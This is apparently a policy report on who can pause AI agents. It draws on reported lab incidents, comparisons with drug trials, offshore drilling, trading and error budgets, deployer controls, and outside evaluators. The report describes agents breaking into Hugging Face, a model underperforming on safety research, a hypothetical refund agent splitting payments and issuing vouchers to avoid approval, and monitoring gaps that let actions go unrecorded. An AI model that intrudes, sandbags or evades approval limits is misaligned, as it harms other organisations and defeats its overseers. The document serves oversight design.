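This release review worked as intended, but it did not stop any running system. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If the faults came from the later training, this plan is reasonable, and new training might remove them. But withholding a model from customers does not control it inside the company, where the next version would run first.

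### Harm, warnings and plans compared

The evidence of danger is strongest when a laboratory pauses a system after it has caused harm. In July hardly anyone could argue that the danger was imaginary, which helps explain why OpenAI accepted such a wide and expensive halt. But a pause after harm comes too late for the first victim. The time taken to notice the harm fell from eight days in July to less than one in September, after OpenAI had extended its monitoring. That is encouraging, but the incidents were quite different, and September's short query to a chatbot may have been easier to recognise than July's campaign by hundreds of agents.

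A capability warning can come before anyone is harmed, and OpenAI acted on the one about Astra within a day. It had already defined "Critical", so its staff did not have to invent a standard while a valuable model was on hold. However, such a trigger covers only the capabilities that a company tests for and only the models that score highly enough. It would probably not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical.

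A planned delay is the least disruptive of the three, because nobody loses work in progress and no agent is interrupted mid-task. It gives a company time to build the monitoring and containment that a later pause will depend on, but it doesn't show that the company could stop a run already under way. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how he would recognise that point. The November delay doesn't provide one either, since Anthropic set its own standard in advance and chose a convenient time to meet it.

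None of these cases clearly shows a safety team stopping a system over the objections of the people running it. The closest is the 20 July case, in which responders ended evaluations and disabled the agents' accounts within hours. The published account refers only to "responders" and "OpenAI", and it does not record whether anyone objected. Anthropic's essay uses "we", which also does not identify who within the company acted. The companies have shown that they can stop their systems, but it is unclear whether anyone below the leadership can make them do so.

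### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that made the decisions. The Hugging Face case is the best corroborated, because the victim described the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. METR's investigation adds independent evidence about the models' conduct and reasoning, but that focus makes it much weaker support for OpenAI's account of its own staff. We depend on OpenAI's account for who saw the message board in May and why the responders advised against stopping in June. OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings when it published its report.

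The public cases are also a small and unusual sample, so the table can't show a typical delay. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, but only a few of those incidents are public in any detail. The table also omits incidents that monitors missed, and the weakness METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring shows how an agent's actions could go unrecorded.

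Refused pauses are even harder to find. The advice of 27 June is public because a disaster followed it. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish the episode, and the same advice might have seemed like good judgement. Successful pauses can also go unrecognised, because nobody can be sure what an agent would have done if the team hadn't stopped it early, and the pause may be recorded as a false alarm.

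These gaps could make laboratories look more or less careful than they are. Laboratories may often stop agents in time without telling anyone, or they may often ignore warnings and avoid harm only by luck. To find out, a laboratory would have to record every request for a pause, including those it refused, with the reasons and what the agent did afterwards. It would also need to publish the totals, because a count of incidents does not show how many warnings preceded them.

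## Stop authority in other industries

AI laboratories have publicly stopped their systems only a few times, and none of those cases clearly shows staff stopping a system against their leaders' wishes. Other industries long ago gave people the power to stop operations, and investigators have examined what happened when nobody used it. Drug trials, offshore drilling, electronic trading and large online services each set up this power differently.

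### Closeness and independence

A safety engineer who works within a training team knows which tools changed recently and which odd results are still unexplained. But she also depends on the team for information and goodwill, and perhaps for her next promotion. Someone in a separate department has less to lose by ordering a pause, but may hear about the odd results late or never.

The chance that a danger leads to a stop is the chance that someone notices it multiplied by the chance that this person then acts. In an invented example, the engineer on the team notices 90% of dangers but stops the work in only 40% of those cases, while an outsider notices 30% and acts on 90% of them. The engineer stops 36% of dangers and the outsider 27%. If the engineer only has to report what she sees, does so 80% of the time, and leaves the decision to the outsider, the result is much better:

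0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 65%

Dividing the work helps here because reporting a problem is less risky for the engineer than stopping her colleagues' work. But it takes longer, which is a serious drawback with agents that act quickly.

| Arrangement | Who may stop | Trigger | Who bears the cost | Who may overrule | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | The sponsor, on the committee's advice | A boundary fixed in advance, or the committee's judgement | The sponsor, and patients if the treatment was good | The sponsor | Well-known cases, but no overall count here |
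| Stop-work authority on US offshore sites | Anyone on site | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | The companies, and the worker if they retaliate | A person chosen by management decides when work resumes | Mostly accidents in which nobody used it |
| Automatic trading limits | Software | An erroneous order, or one beyond a preset limit | The firm, and customers whose orders wait | Not clear from the Knight case | Knight had a few, but none that stopped its faulty system |
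| Error budget | Reliability engineers | Too many failed requests in four weeks | Developers, whose releases wait | Presumably the executives who agreed to it | Google's own accounts |

### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who examine a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running. The committee can see if more deaths are occurring in one group, but the trial team in a blinded trial can't, because neither patients nor the staff who treat them know who is receiving the new drug. The sponsor, usually a drug company, sets up the committee. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), a law firm's summary, the committee is independent of the trial team and advises the sponsor on whether to continue, modify or end the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)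 requires a committee only for emergency research that is exempt from the usual requirement for informed consent.

The sponsor of a clinical trial makes the final decision to end it, as National Law Review notes, so the data monitoring committee doesn't have stop authority in the strict sense. But a sponsor can't easily hide that it ignored a warning. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* reports that the FDA advises committees to make clear recommendations and keep minutes, which the agency can request after the trial. The FDA also recommends that sponsors report every committee recommendation about a product's safety. This advice comes from a non-binding draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but a company seeking FDA approval for a drug has good reason to follow it.

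Committees often work with a stopping boundary, a result chosen before the trial at which they would recommend ending it. Take an invented trial with two groups of equal size. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. The committee plans to look at the data twice, and to recommend stopping if the drug group has at least 9 of the first 10 deaths or at least 15 of the first 20. A drug with no effect would reach these boundaries by chance this often:

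9 or more of 10 deaths: 11 ÷ 1,024 = 1.1%

15 or more of 20 deaths: 21,700 ÷ 1,048,576 = 2.1%

Some trials would cross both boundaries, so the total chance of a false alarm is 2.7%. If the drug tripled the risk of death, the committee would recommend stopping at the first look 24% of the time, and by the second look 63% of the time.

Each additional look at the data raises the risk of a false alarm, so a committee that checked whenever it felt uneasy would stop too many good trials. A fixed boundary also makes bad results harder to explain away. When the count reaches 15 deaths against 5, a sponsor that has spent heavily on the drug can probably think of a reason to wait for more data.

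One well-known case is the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone treatment after the menopause. In 2002 its monitoring board recommended ending the trial of oestrogen combined with progestin about three years early, because the number of breast cancers had crossed the boundary for harm, and the trial stopped. A single case can't show how often sponsors reject such advice.

### Stop-work authority and the Deepwater Horizon

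Stop-work authority lets anyone on a hazardous site halt a dangerous job. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP, which was drilling the well, the rig's owner Transocean and the contractor Halliburton all had policies on stopping unsafe work. Transocean required its employees to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. Every witness told the federal panel investigating the disaster that they knew about the authority, but nobody used it that day. The panel's report is on the website of BSEE, the offshore safety regulator.

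The panel called the crew's failure to stop work a contributing cause of the blowout, but it found no evidence that the crew were aware of the many anomalies on 19 and 20 April. The right to stop work is little use to people who don't recognise the danger. An audit the month before had reported supervisors' concern that front-line workers "don't know what they don't know". The same audit praised the rig's strong team culture and high levels of trust, which were evidently not enough to make the crew stop work.

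BP's onshore managers had the distance that the crew lacked, but they did not make up for this. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found that the rig was sending data to shore, but that apparently nobody in authority there had to examine the test results before work could continue.

The crew also had a financial reason to keep going. Cost-related measures determined 60% of rig employees' bonuses and safety only 20%. The panel concluded that the bonus formula created conflicting priorities, though it found no evidence that Transocean directly rewarded anyone for postponing maintenance.

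Other accidents provide clearer evidence of fear. In *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recalls its investigation of a 1999 fire at the Tosco refinery in California, where workers had felt pressure from production not to stop work. In 2012, an explosion during welding killed three people on Black Elk Energy's offshore platform. All 24 people on the platform worked for contractors, and BSEE found that fear of being fired had kept contractors from stopping the job.

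*Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (April 2013) added stop-work authority to BSEE's offshore safety rules. The rule gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that poses an imminent danger. The CSB doubts that this is enough, because BP and Transocean already had similar programmes when the well blew out.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) objects in particular to making workers responsible for stopping work. If they halt the job, they may face criticism or worse, and if they don't, the company can blame them for the accident. Some may prefer not to notice a problem. The CSB also thinks that waiting until danger is "imminent" is too late. Oil wells have several barriers so that the failure of one is not immediately dangerous, and the CSB would allow a stop as soon as a critical barrier is lost.

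In Norway, safety representatives elected by the workers may halt immediately dangerous work and are not liable for the company's losses. The work stays stopped until the labour inspectorate decides whether it may continue, whereas under the American rule a person chosen by management decides when work resumes. In the UK, if two or more representatives believe there is an imminent risk, they inform the installation's manager, who must report it to the regulator. The regulator can then prohibit the work. Neither Norway nor the UK requires the representatives to stop work.

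Most of this evidence comes from accident investigations, which rarely cover jobs that someone stopped in time. It is therefore more useful for understanding why people failed to use stop authority than for estimating how often they use it.

### Automatic limits and Knight Capital

Trading software can lose large sums before anyone understands what has gone wrong, so brokers need limits that work automatically. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers with market access to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset limits on credit or capital. A kill switch is a less selective control that disconnects a trading system from the market, often on a person's command.

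Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lacked adequate controls of either kind on the system that sent its orders to market. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers in late July 2012. On 1 August, customer orders activated old code on that server. The old code did not record when those orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to market. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

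Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the limit didn't stop the trading because Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

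Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. But the tool on their screens didn't display the limits, its figures lagged in heavy trading, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a half-hour review like the one in OpenAI's August rule would have cost about $300 million.

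The people who checked Knight's controls were not independent enough either. A senior member of the relevant business unit had to approve their reviews, which never considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

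Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them. The case is good evidence of what happens without an effective limit, but not of how well such limits work in firms that have them.

### Error budgets at Google

Site reliability engineers keep large online services running. They often disagree with developers, who want to release new features, because any change may break something. An error budget settles much of this argument in advance by limiting how many failures the service may have.

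If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, 0.1% may fail. For a service that receives 100 million requests in four weeks, the budget is

100,000,000 × 0.1% = 100,000 failed requests

A complete outage of about 40 minutes is 0.1% of four weeks. Google prefers to count requests instead of time, according to *Embracing Risk*, because a service that runs all over the world is almost always working somewhere.

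Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks halts all changes and releases, with some exceptions. In a scenario published by Google, ordinary background errors use up half the budget. That would leave 50,000 failures in the example above, or about 20 minutes of complete outage. Reliability engineers receive an automatic alert, then ask the developers for help. If the budget runs out before anyone has found the cause, the reliability engineers block releases.

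They can do this without winning an argument because, as Google explains, executives, product owners, developers and reliability engineers have already agreed on the target and on what happens if the service misses it. An executive could presumably still make an exception, but only by going back on that agreement. The example policy says that the halt is not a punishment and gives the team "permission to focus exclusively on reliability".

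If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and some will almost inevitably break when releases resume. Google (2018) says it has seen this happen, which suggests that its engineers do freeze releases. However, this evidence comes from the company that promotes the method, and it doesn't include the number of freezes or exceptions. A freeze stops changes to a service but leaves it running. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a ban on new tools and permissions until the existing ones are working safely.

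### Four conditions, tested on AI agents

Of the conditions that might make people use a power to stop, agreeing on triggers in advance has the best support. Drug trials and error budgets both depend on it. But Knight's $2 million limit shows that a trigger is useless unless it leads to an action. The CSB's argument about barriers suggests a good trigger for AI agents. If an agent gets through one of three barriers between it and the internet, the company should pause the agent even though the other two still hold.

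A company could also adapt the stopping boundaries used in drug trials. It could divide similar internal tasks equally between a new model and its predecessor, and pause the new one if it caused at least 15 of the first 20 serious incidents. This would detect a moderate increase in misbehaviour reasonably well, but it would be much too slow for severe misbehaviour, since the company would have to wait for up to 20 serious incidents before acting.

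The evidence for a separate reporting line is more mixed. Knight's reviewers needed approval from the business they were reviewing, which is a good reason to keep an AI safety team's reporting line outside the research organisation. But BP's onshore managers were at a distance from the rig and still didn't stop the work. Data monitoring committees combine independence with direct access to the results, so they don't have to rely on the trial team to tell them something is wrong. An AI safety team would need its own access to monitoring data.

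Laboratories could go further and copy the blinding. A training team that can't see the monitors' results can't adjust the model to produce fewer alerts while behaving no better. But the team is often best placed to explain a false alarm, so a reasonable compromise would be to show it the records of a particular alert but not the full results.

Protection from retaliation matters, since fear of dismissal kept the Black Elk contractors from stopping the job even though they were in physical danger. Laboratory staff usually aren't in danger themselves, so they have less personal reason to risk dismissal by stopping an agent, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers may have made some of them more cautious. Norway's combination of a right to stop, no duty to use it and no liability for the resulting losses would suit most laboratory staff, but it would suit on-call engineers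 less well because responding to alerts is their job. Software that orders the first pause can protect these engineers, since nobody can then blame an individual for it.

Routine use of stop authority in small cases has the weakest support. Teams that freeze releases after ordinary outages may plausibly find it easier to do so after a serious one. But Transocean's "time out for safety" programme covered both planned and unplanned stops, and its crew still carried on. It would be useful to know how often they had used the programme before.

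AI companies can practice small pauses often, because stopping one agent's session disrupts little work. But if software orders nearly all of these pauses, staff get little experience making the decision themselves. A company could have its on-call engineers occasionally halt and restart a real training run when nothing is wrong.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster suggests that people also need to be able to recognise the danger. The advice in June 2026 not to stop OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation looks more like Deepwater Horizon than Black Elk, since there is no public evidence that the on-call responders were afraid to stop it. Better protection from retaliation would not have changed their judgement, but training on earlier incidents might have.

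### Where the comparisons fail

Misaligned conduct may be harder to define than a clinical trial outcome such as death, and harder to count than failed requests. Astra's underperformance on safety research, for example, looked much like ordinary poor work. An agent that breaks a rule may still complete its task and satisfy its user.

A count of detected incidents can also fall because a model has become harder to monitor. Drug trial monitoring committees don't have this problem, because a drug can't learn to conceal the deaths it causes.

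An error budget also assumes that some failures are acceptable. If a company ran 10 million agent sessions and aimed for 99.9% to be free of misconduct, it would be accepting misconduct in 10,000 of them. That might be tolerable if the agents had only posted results in the wrong place, but not if they had broken into other organisations' computers. A budget therefore suits minor faults, while a single break-in should be enough to stop the agents.

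Trading is a closer match in one respect, because an automatic limit can stop a program based on how many shares it has bought, regardless of why it is buying them. Software can likewise count an agent's deletions, new accounts and outside connections, and stop it when it exceeds a limit, without judging its intentions. Stopping misconduct that can't be counted this way, such as quietly doing poor work, still depends on people who know what to look for and can safely act on incomplete evidence.

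## Companies that run agents built by others

A company can count an agent's actions without access to the model behind it, so it can set limits of this kind even if another firm built the model. A bank, hospital or software firm in this position can't retrain the model or inspect its internal activity. But it controls the logins, tools, data and network connection that the agent needs to do anything inside the company.

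### What the company controls

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book appointments, and the agent starts opening patient records it has no reason to read. The hospital can revoke the agent's login to the records system without asking the supplier. The agent may keep trying, but the system will block it. However, the hospital can't recover anything the agent has already sent elsewhere, and it can't study the model's internals to find out what went wrong.

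Such a company can also monitor less than a laboratory can. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for supervising running agents, developed in the model risk group at the bank Barclays. The paper notes that some agent software reports an agent's plans and use of memory, while a simple connection to a supplier's model mostly reveals the agent's actions.

The supplier can change the model, too. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that instructions that worked reliably may produce different behaviour after the supplier updates the model or its safety policy, even if the company has changed nothing. A supplier may also pause or withdraw a model because it has a replacement or has discovered a danger, which can stop its customers' agents from working. Hydari and colleagues recommend a model gateway, which is software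 between a company's agents and their models that lets the company switch models without rewriting every agent. The company still has to test the replacement, preferably while the old model is available for comparison.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies that use outside suppliers' agents to ask for separate keys with limited permissions and for logs of each agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the company might keep the agent away from sensitive data. In one IMDA case study, the drug company MSD by default confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's platform.

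A deploying company has one advantage over the laboratory, which is that it knows exactly what its agent is for. A shop can decide how much money its agent should be able to refund and enforce that limit through its payment system, but a laboratory with millions of users can't make that decision for each shop.

### Setting up stop authority

The company should begin with an inventory, since nobody can stop an agent they don't know about. The inventory should list each agent's purpose, model version, tools and credentials, any other agents it can start, and how to stop it. Staff might not report agents they set up for themselves. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity from one central system. If the company's other systems refuse agents without one of these identities, staff will have to register an agent before it can do much.

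Each agent needs a named owner who is accountable for its work. IMDA would also accept a department or a supervising agent as the owner, but a named person is better because someone has to be reachable when the agent misbehaves.

The company should be able to withdraw each permission from each agent separately. If twelve agents share one key to the payment system, revoking it to block one agent also blocks the other eleven. An agent with separate keys for reading orders, sending messages and paying refunds can lose the refund key and keep doing its other work. Wang and colleagues point out that any helper agents it has started may need to lose the permission too, or they could do the forbidden work for it.

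A safety or security team outside the business unit should have the authority to withdraw any of these permissions without the owner's consent, and the technical access to do so itself at any hour. In a small firm, one IT manager could hold this authority, provided that they don't also own the agent.

People must then be able to do the agent's work by hand. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a process once agents have taken it over. The company needs written instructions, logins that still work and people who have practised recently. It should also work out how much work they could handle. If an agent closes 400 cases a day and the trained staff can close 100, they need to know in advance which 100 matter most.

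Regular drills test the whole arrangement. At a quiet hour, the security team withdraws one permission from a live agent, times how long the agent can still use it, and checks whether the agent finds another way to do the same thing. Staff run the process by hand for an hour before the team restores the permission. A drill might reveal that a revoked key still works for 20 minutes because another system stored the old approval. That delay would be much more damaging in a real emergency.

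### A refund agent that exceeds its limits

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer's agent reads complaints, checks orders and pays refunds of up to $100. A person must approve anything larger. The agent normally pays about 40 refunds an hour, averaging $30, for a total of $1,200. The payment system also blocks it from paying more than $2,000 in any hour.

At 9:00 one morning, the supplier moves the agent to an updated model. The agent starts splitting large refunds into several payments below $100, so that none of them needs approval. It now makes about 100 payments an hour, averaging $80:

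100 × $80 = $8,000 an hour

$2,000 ÷ $8,000 an hour = 15 minutes

At 9:15 the payment system blocks the next payment and pages the security engineer on call. The agent switches to another tool and starts issuing store vouchers, which nobody had thought to limit.

By 9:25 the engineer has found several orders with three or four refunds each, followed by a series of vouchers. She doesn't know whether the customers deserved the money, but the agent has avoided an approval it was supposed to seek, so she withdraws its permission to pay refunds and issue vouchers. She also stops it from sending messages, because it might promise customers money. The agent can still read orders and draft replies for staff to check.

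The head of customer service, who owns the agent, objects because a sale has just ended and the queue is long. He can appeal to the chief operating officer, but the permissions stay withdrawn in the meantime. Six trained staff take over, each able to settle five refunds an hour. That makes 30 an hour instead of the usual 40, so 80 unsettled refunds build up over an eight-hour day.

The retailer can't retrain the model, so its engineers test its behavior in a copy of the company's systems with simulated payments, running the morning's cases many times on both versions. The new version splits about a third of the large refunds, and the old one splits none. The supplier will withdraw the old version in a month, so going back to it would only postpone the problem.

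A more lasting fix is to change the payment system. The retailer replaces the $100 limit per payment with a $100 limit per order that covers both refunds and vouchers, and it counts vouchers toward the hourly ceiling. The model may still split a refund, but the payment system will block any payment that takes the order over $100. To approve the restart, the security team needs evidence only that the agent can't give away more than $100 on an order without a person's approval. Engineers spend two days trying to break the new limit, including with cancelled orders and duplicate accounts.

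The head of security then approves restarting the agent on one complaint in ten, and on all complaints a week later if nothing goes wrong. The owner can request the restart but can't approve it alone. The incident has cost the retailer up to $2,000 in refunds, plus the vouchers the agent issued in ten minutes. Without the hourly ceiling, which also triggered the alert, the agent could have paid out $64,000 in an eight-hour day.

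### What published frameworks provide

The engineer in this example can act over the owner's objection. Three published frameworks describe in some detail how to stop an agent but are less clear about who has this power.

| Framework | Who or what may intervene | How anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTSAFE | Monitoring software, and people who review high-impact actions; each company assigns the roles | Not at all; it has a plan for testing |
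| MI9 | A software controller, with human review at some levels | On 1,033 simulated scenarios |
| Singapore's framework | Software or a human supervisor, under rules that each company sets | No test of the framework as a whole; it includes companies' accounts of their own agents |

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) requires an agent to submit high-impact actions to a person, who can approve, change or refuse them. Separate "guardian agents" monitor for problems. Responses range from slowing the agent's tool calls to an irreversible kill switch. A chart for each deployment shows who is responsible for what. In the paper's hospital example, clinicians approve the agent's diagnostic work and the IT team is accountable for enforcing its limits. This comes close to stop authority, but the example does not specify whether the IT team could stop the agent if the clinicians objected.

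AGENTSAFE also proposes that companies promise how fast they can stop an agent. For instance, a hospital might promise to stop unauthorised attempts to read patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. Khan and colleagues plan to use 50 to 100 test scenarios, which is far too few to support such a promise if each runs only once. Showing with 95% confidence that the system met the target would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

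In MI9, a software controller combines the warnings from several monitors and chooses one of four responses. It can watch the agent more closely and add human checkpoints, or let the agent finish its current task but make no new plans until someone has reviewed it. It can also take away some of the agent's tools, or move the agent to an environment where the tools return realistic but harmless responses, so that staff can see what it would have done next. The company decides which problems lead to which response. MI9 refers to human overseers but doesn't specify which of them may order a halt or lift one.

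In its simulated test, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts as they happened. The best alternative in the comparison blocked about 12%. These results are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a bank, because Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and monitoring logs and judged the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

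If events reach one of MI9's monitors too late, the monitor may miss a violation, but it is designed never to halt legitimate work by mistake. The MI9 paper justifies this choice by arguing that a mistaken halt often does more harm than an occasional miss. That may be true of routine office work, but it is a poor rule for large payments or patient records.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA suggests halting an agent after a serious alert until a person has assessed it, and refusing actions by default if supervisors can't be reached. It assigns monitoring to product teams and incident response to cybersecurity teams, but doesn't settle which team prevails if they disagree about a halt.

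IMDA's case studies show companies limiting what agents can do. Dayos, which makes business automation software, lets its agent handle low-risk IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. These make up 60% of requests. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study doesn't report how often these limits prevented harm.

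### How well users supervise agents

All three frameworks rely on people to review some of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.)

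Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are probably unusual in other ways too.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Both reasons are about getting the work done, so frequent interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

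Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), although an agent may have more opportunities to go wrong on complex tasks.

These figures cover only one supplier's models, and software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't see reviews elsewhere in its customers' systems.

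Even when a person is involved, they may approve a dangerous action. In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 89% of the commands. At those rates, people would let through 864 of 1,000 such commands, and the classifier would let through 110. If people then reviewed those 110 and again refused 13.6%, about 95 would still get through.

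The testers may have been less careful than employees would be with their own company's systems, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but wants more independent confirmation. He is also looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

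Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The most persistent agents are therefore reviewed by humans, who did much worse in the study, though a user who knows about the earlier blocks may be more careful than usual.

### When a pause comes too late

In 2026 a coding agent took seconds to delete the live database that a firm's business depended on. Even an alert person needs longer than that to notice such a command, understand it and stop the agent. OpenAI's Control Room, which has a delay of up to 35 seconds, would also have been too slow. A halt within 200 milliseconds would help only if software recognised the command as dangerous before the database carried it out.

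Requiring staff to approve every irreversible action would help somewhat, but less than it seems. If a company's agents made 100,000 tool calls a day and 0.8% were irreversible, staff would receive 800 requests. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 27 staff hours a day, and the reviewers might still approve most of the dangerous actions.

The company has to set limits on the worst actions before the agent starts. An agent meant to test code should have no credential that can delete live data. IMDA prefers such access controls to written instructions, which an agent may ignore. Hydari and colleagues would let agents do low-risk, reversible work alone and act within fixed limits on moderately risky tasks, but would require a person to authorise any change to a production database. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) also uses contracts built into the application to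 limit which actions an agent can carry out.

At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, the human resources director sets limits for the payroll agent before each monthly run. The director chooses a maximum for the total bank transfer and specifies which employee records the agent can use. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them, so the block doesn't depend on a person noticing the mistake in time. The director could still set the maximum too high, but can take as long as necessary to choose it.

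With similar limits, a database could hide deleted data for seven days before erasing it, and only a database administrator could shorten the wait. The company should also keep backups under a separate account that the agent can't reach. An agent could still make the database unavailable for an afternoon, but staff would have a week to notice the deletion and reverse it.

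## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

A company that sets its own limits on agents can also loosen them, and hardly anyone outside would know. Evaluators, industry agreements and laws could make it harder to do so unnoticed. Most of them let outsiders examine a company's conduct, report on it or punish it later, but very few let an outsider stop a running system.

| Outside check | What it lets outsiders do | Can they stop a running system? | Status |
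|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Inspect models and records, and publish findings | No | At work in Anthropic; agreements signed at OpenAI |
| White House accord | Audit safety controls | No | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Planned standards body | Set benchmarks and perhaps test models | Not in the reported plans | Launch hoped for by early 2027 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Demand documents, test models, impose fines | The Commission can require a model's withdrawal from the EU market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
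| EU rules on high-risk systems | Inspect systems and impose fines | Authorities can require withdrawal, and the company using the system must suspend a risky one | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Receive reports and seek fines | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Receive reports and seek fines | No | From January 2027 |

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

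An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that all leading laboratories admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

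This went well beyond earlier practice. METR had worked with GPT-4 and Claude, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should call that work an audit. METR was bound by non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect a release.

Anthropic has come fairly close to its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR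 as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Other evaluators at Anthropic are less independent. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

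OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
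| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors have much less than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that embedded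 evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

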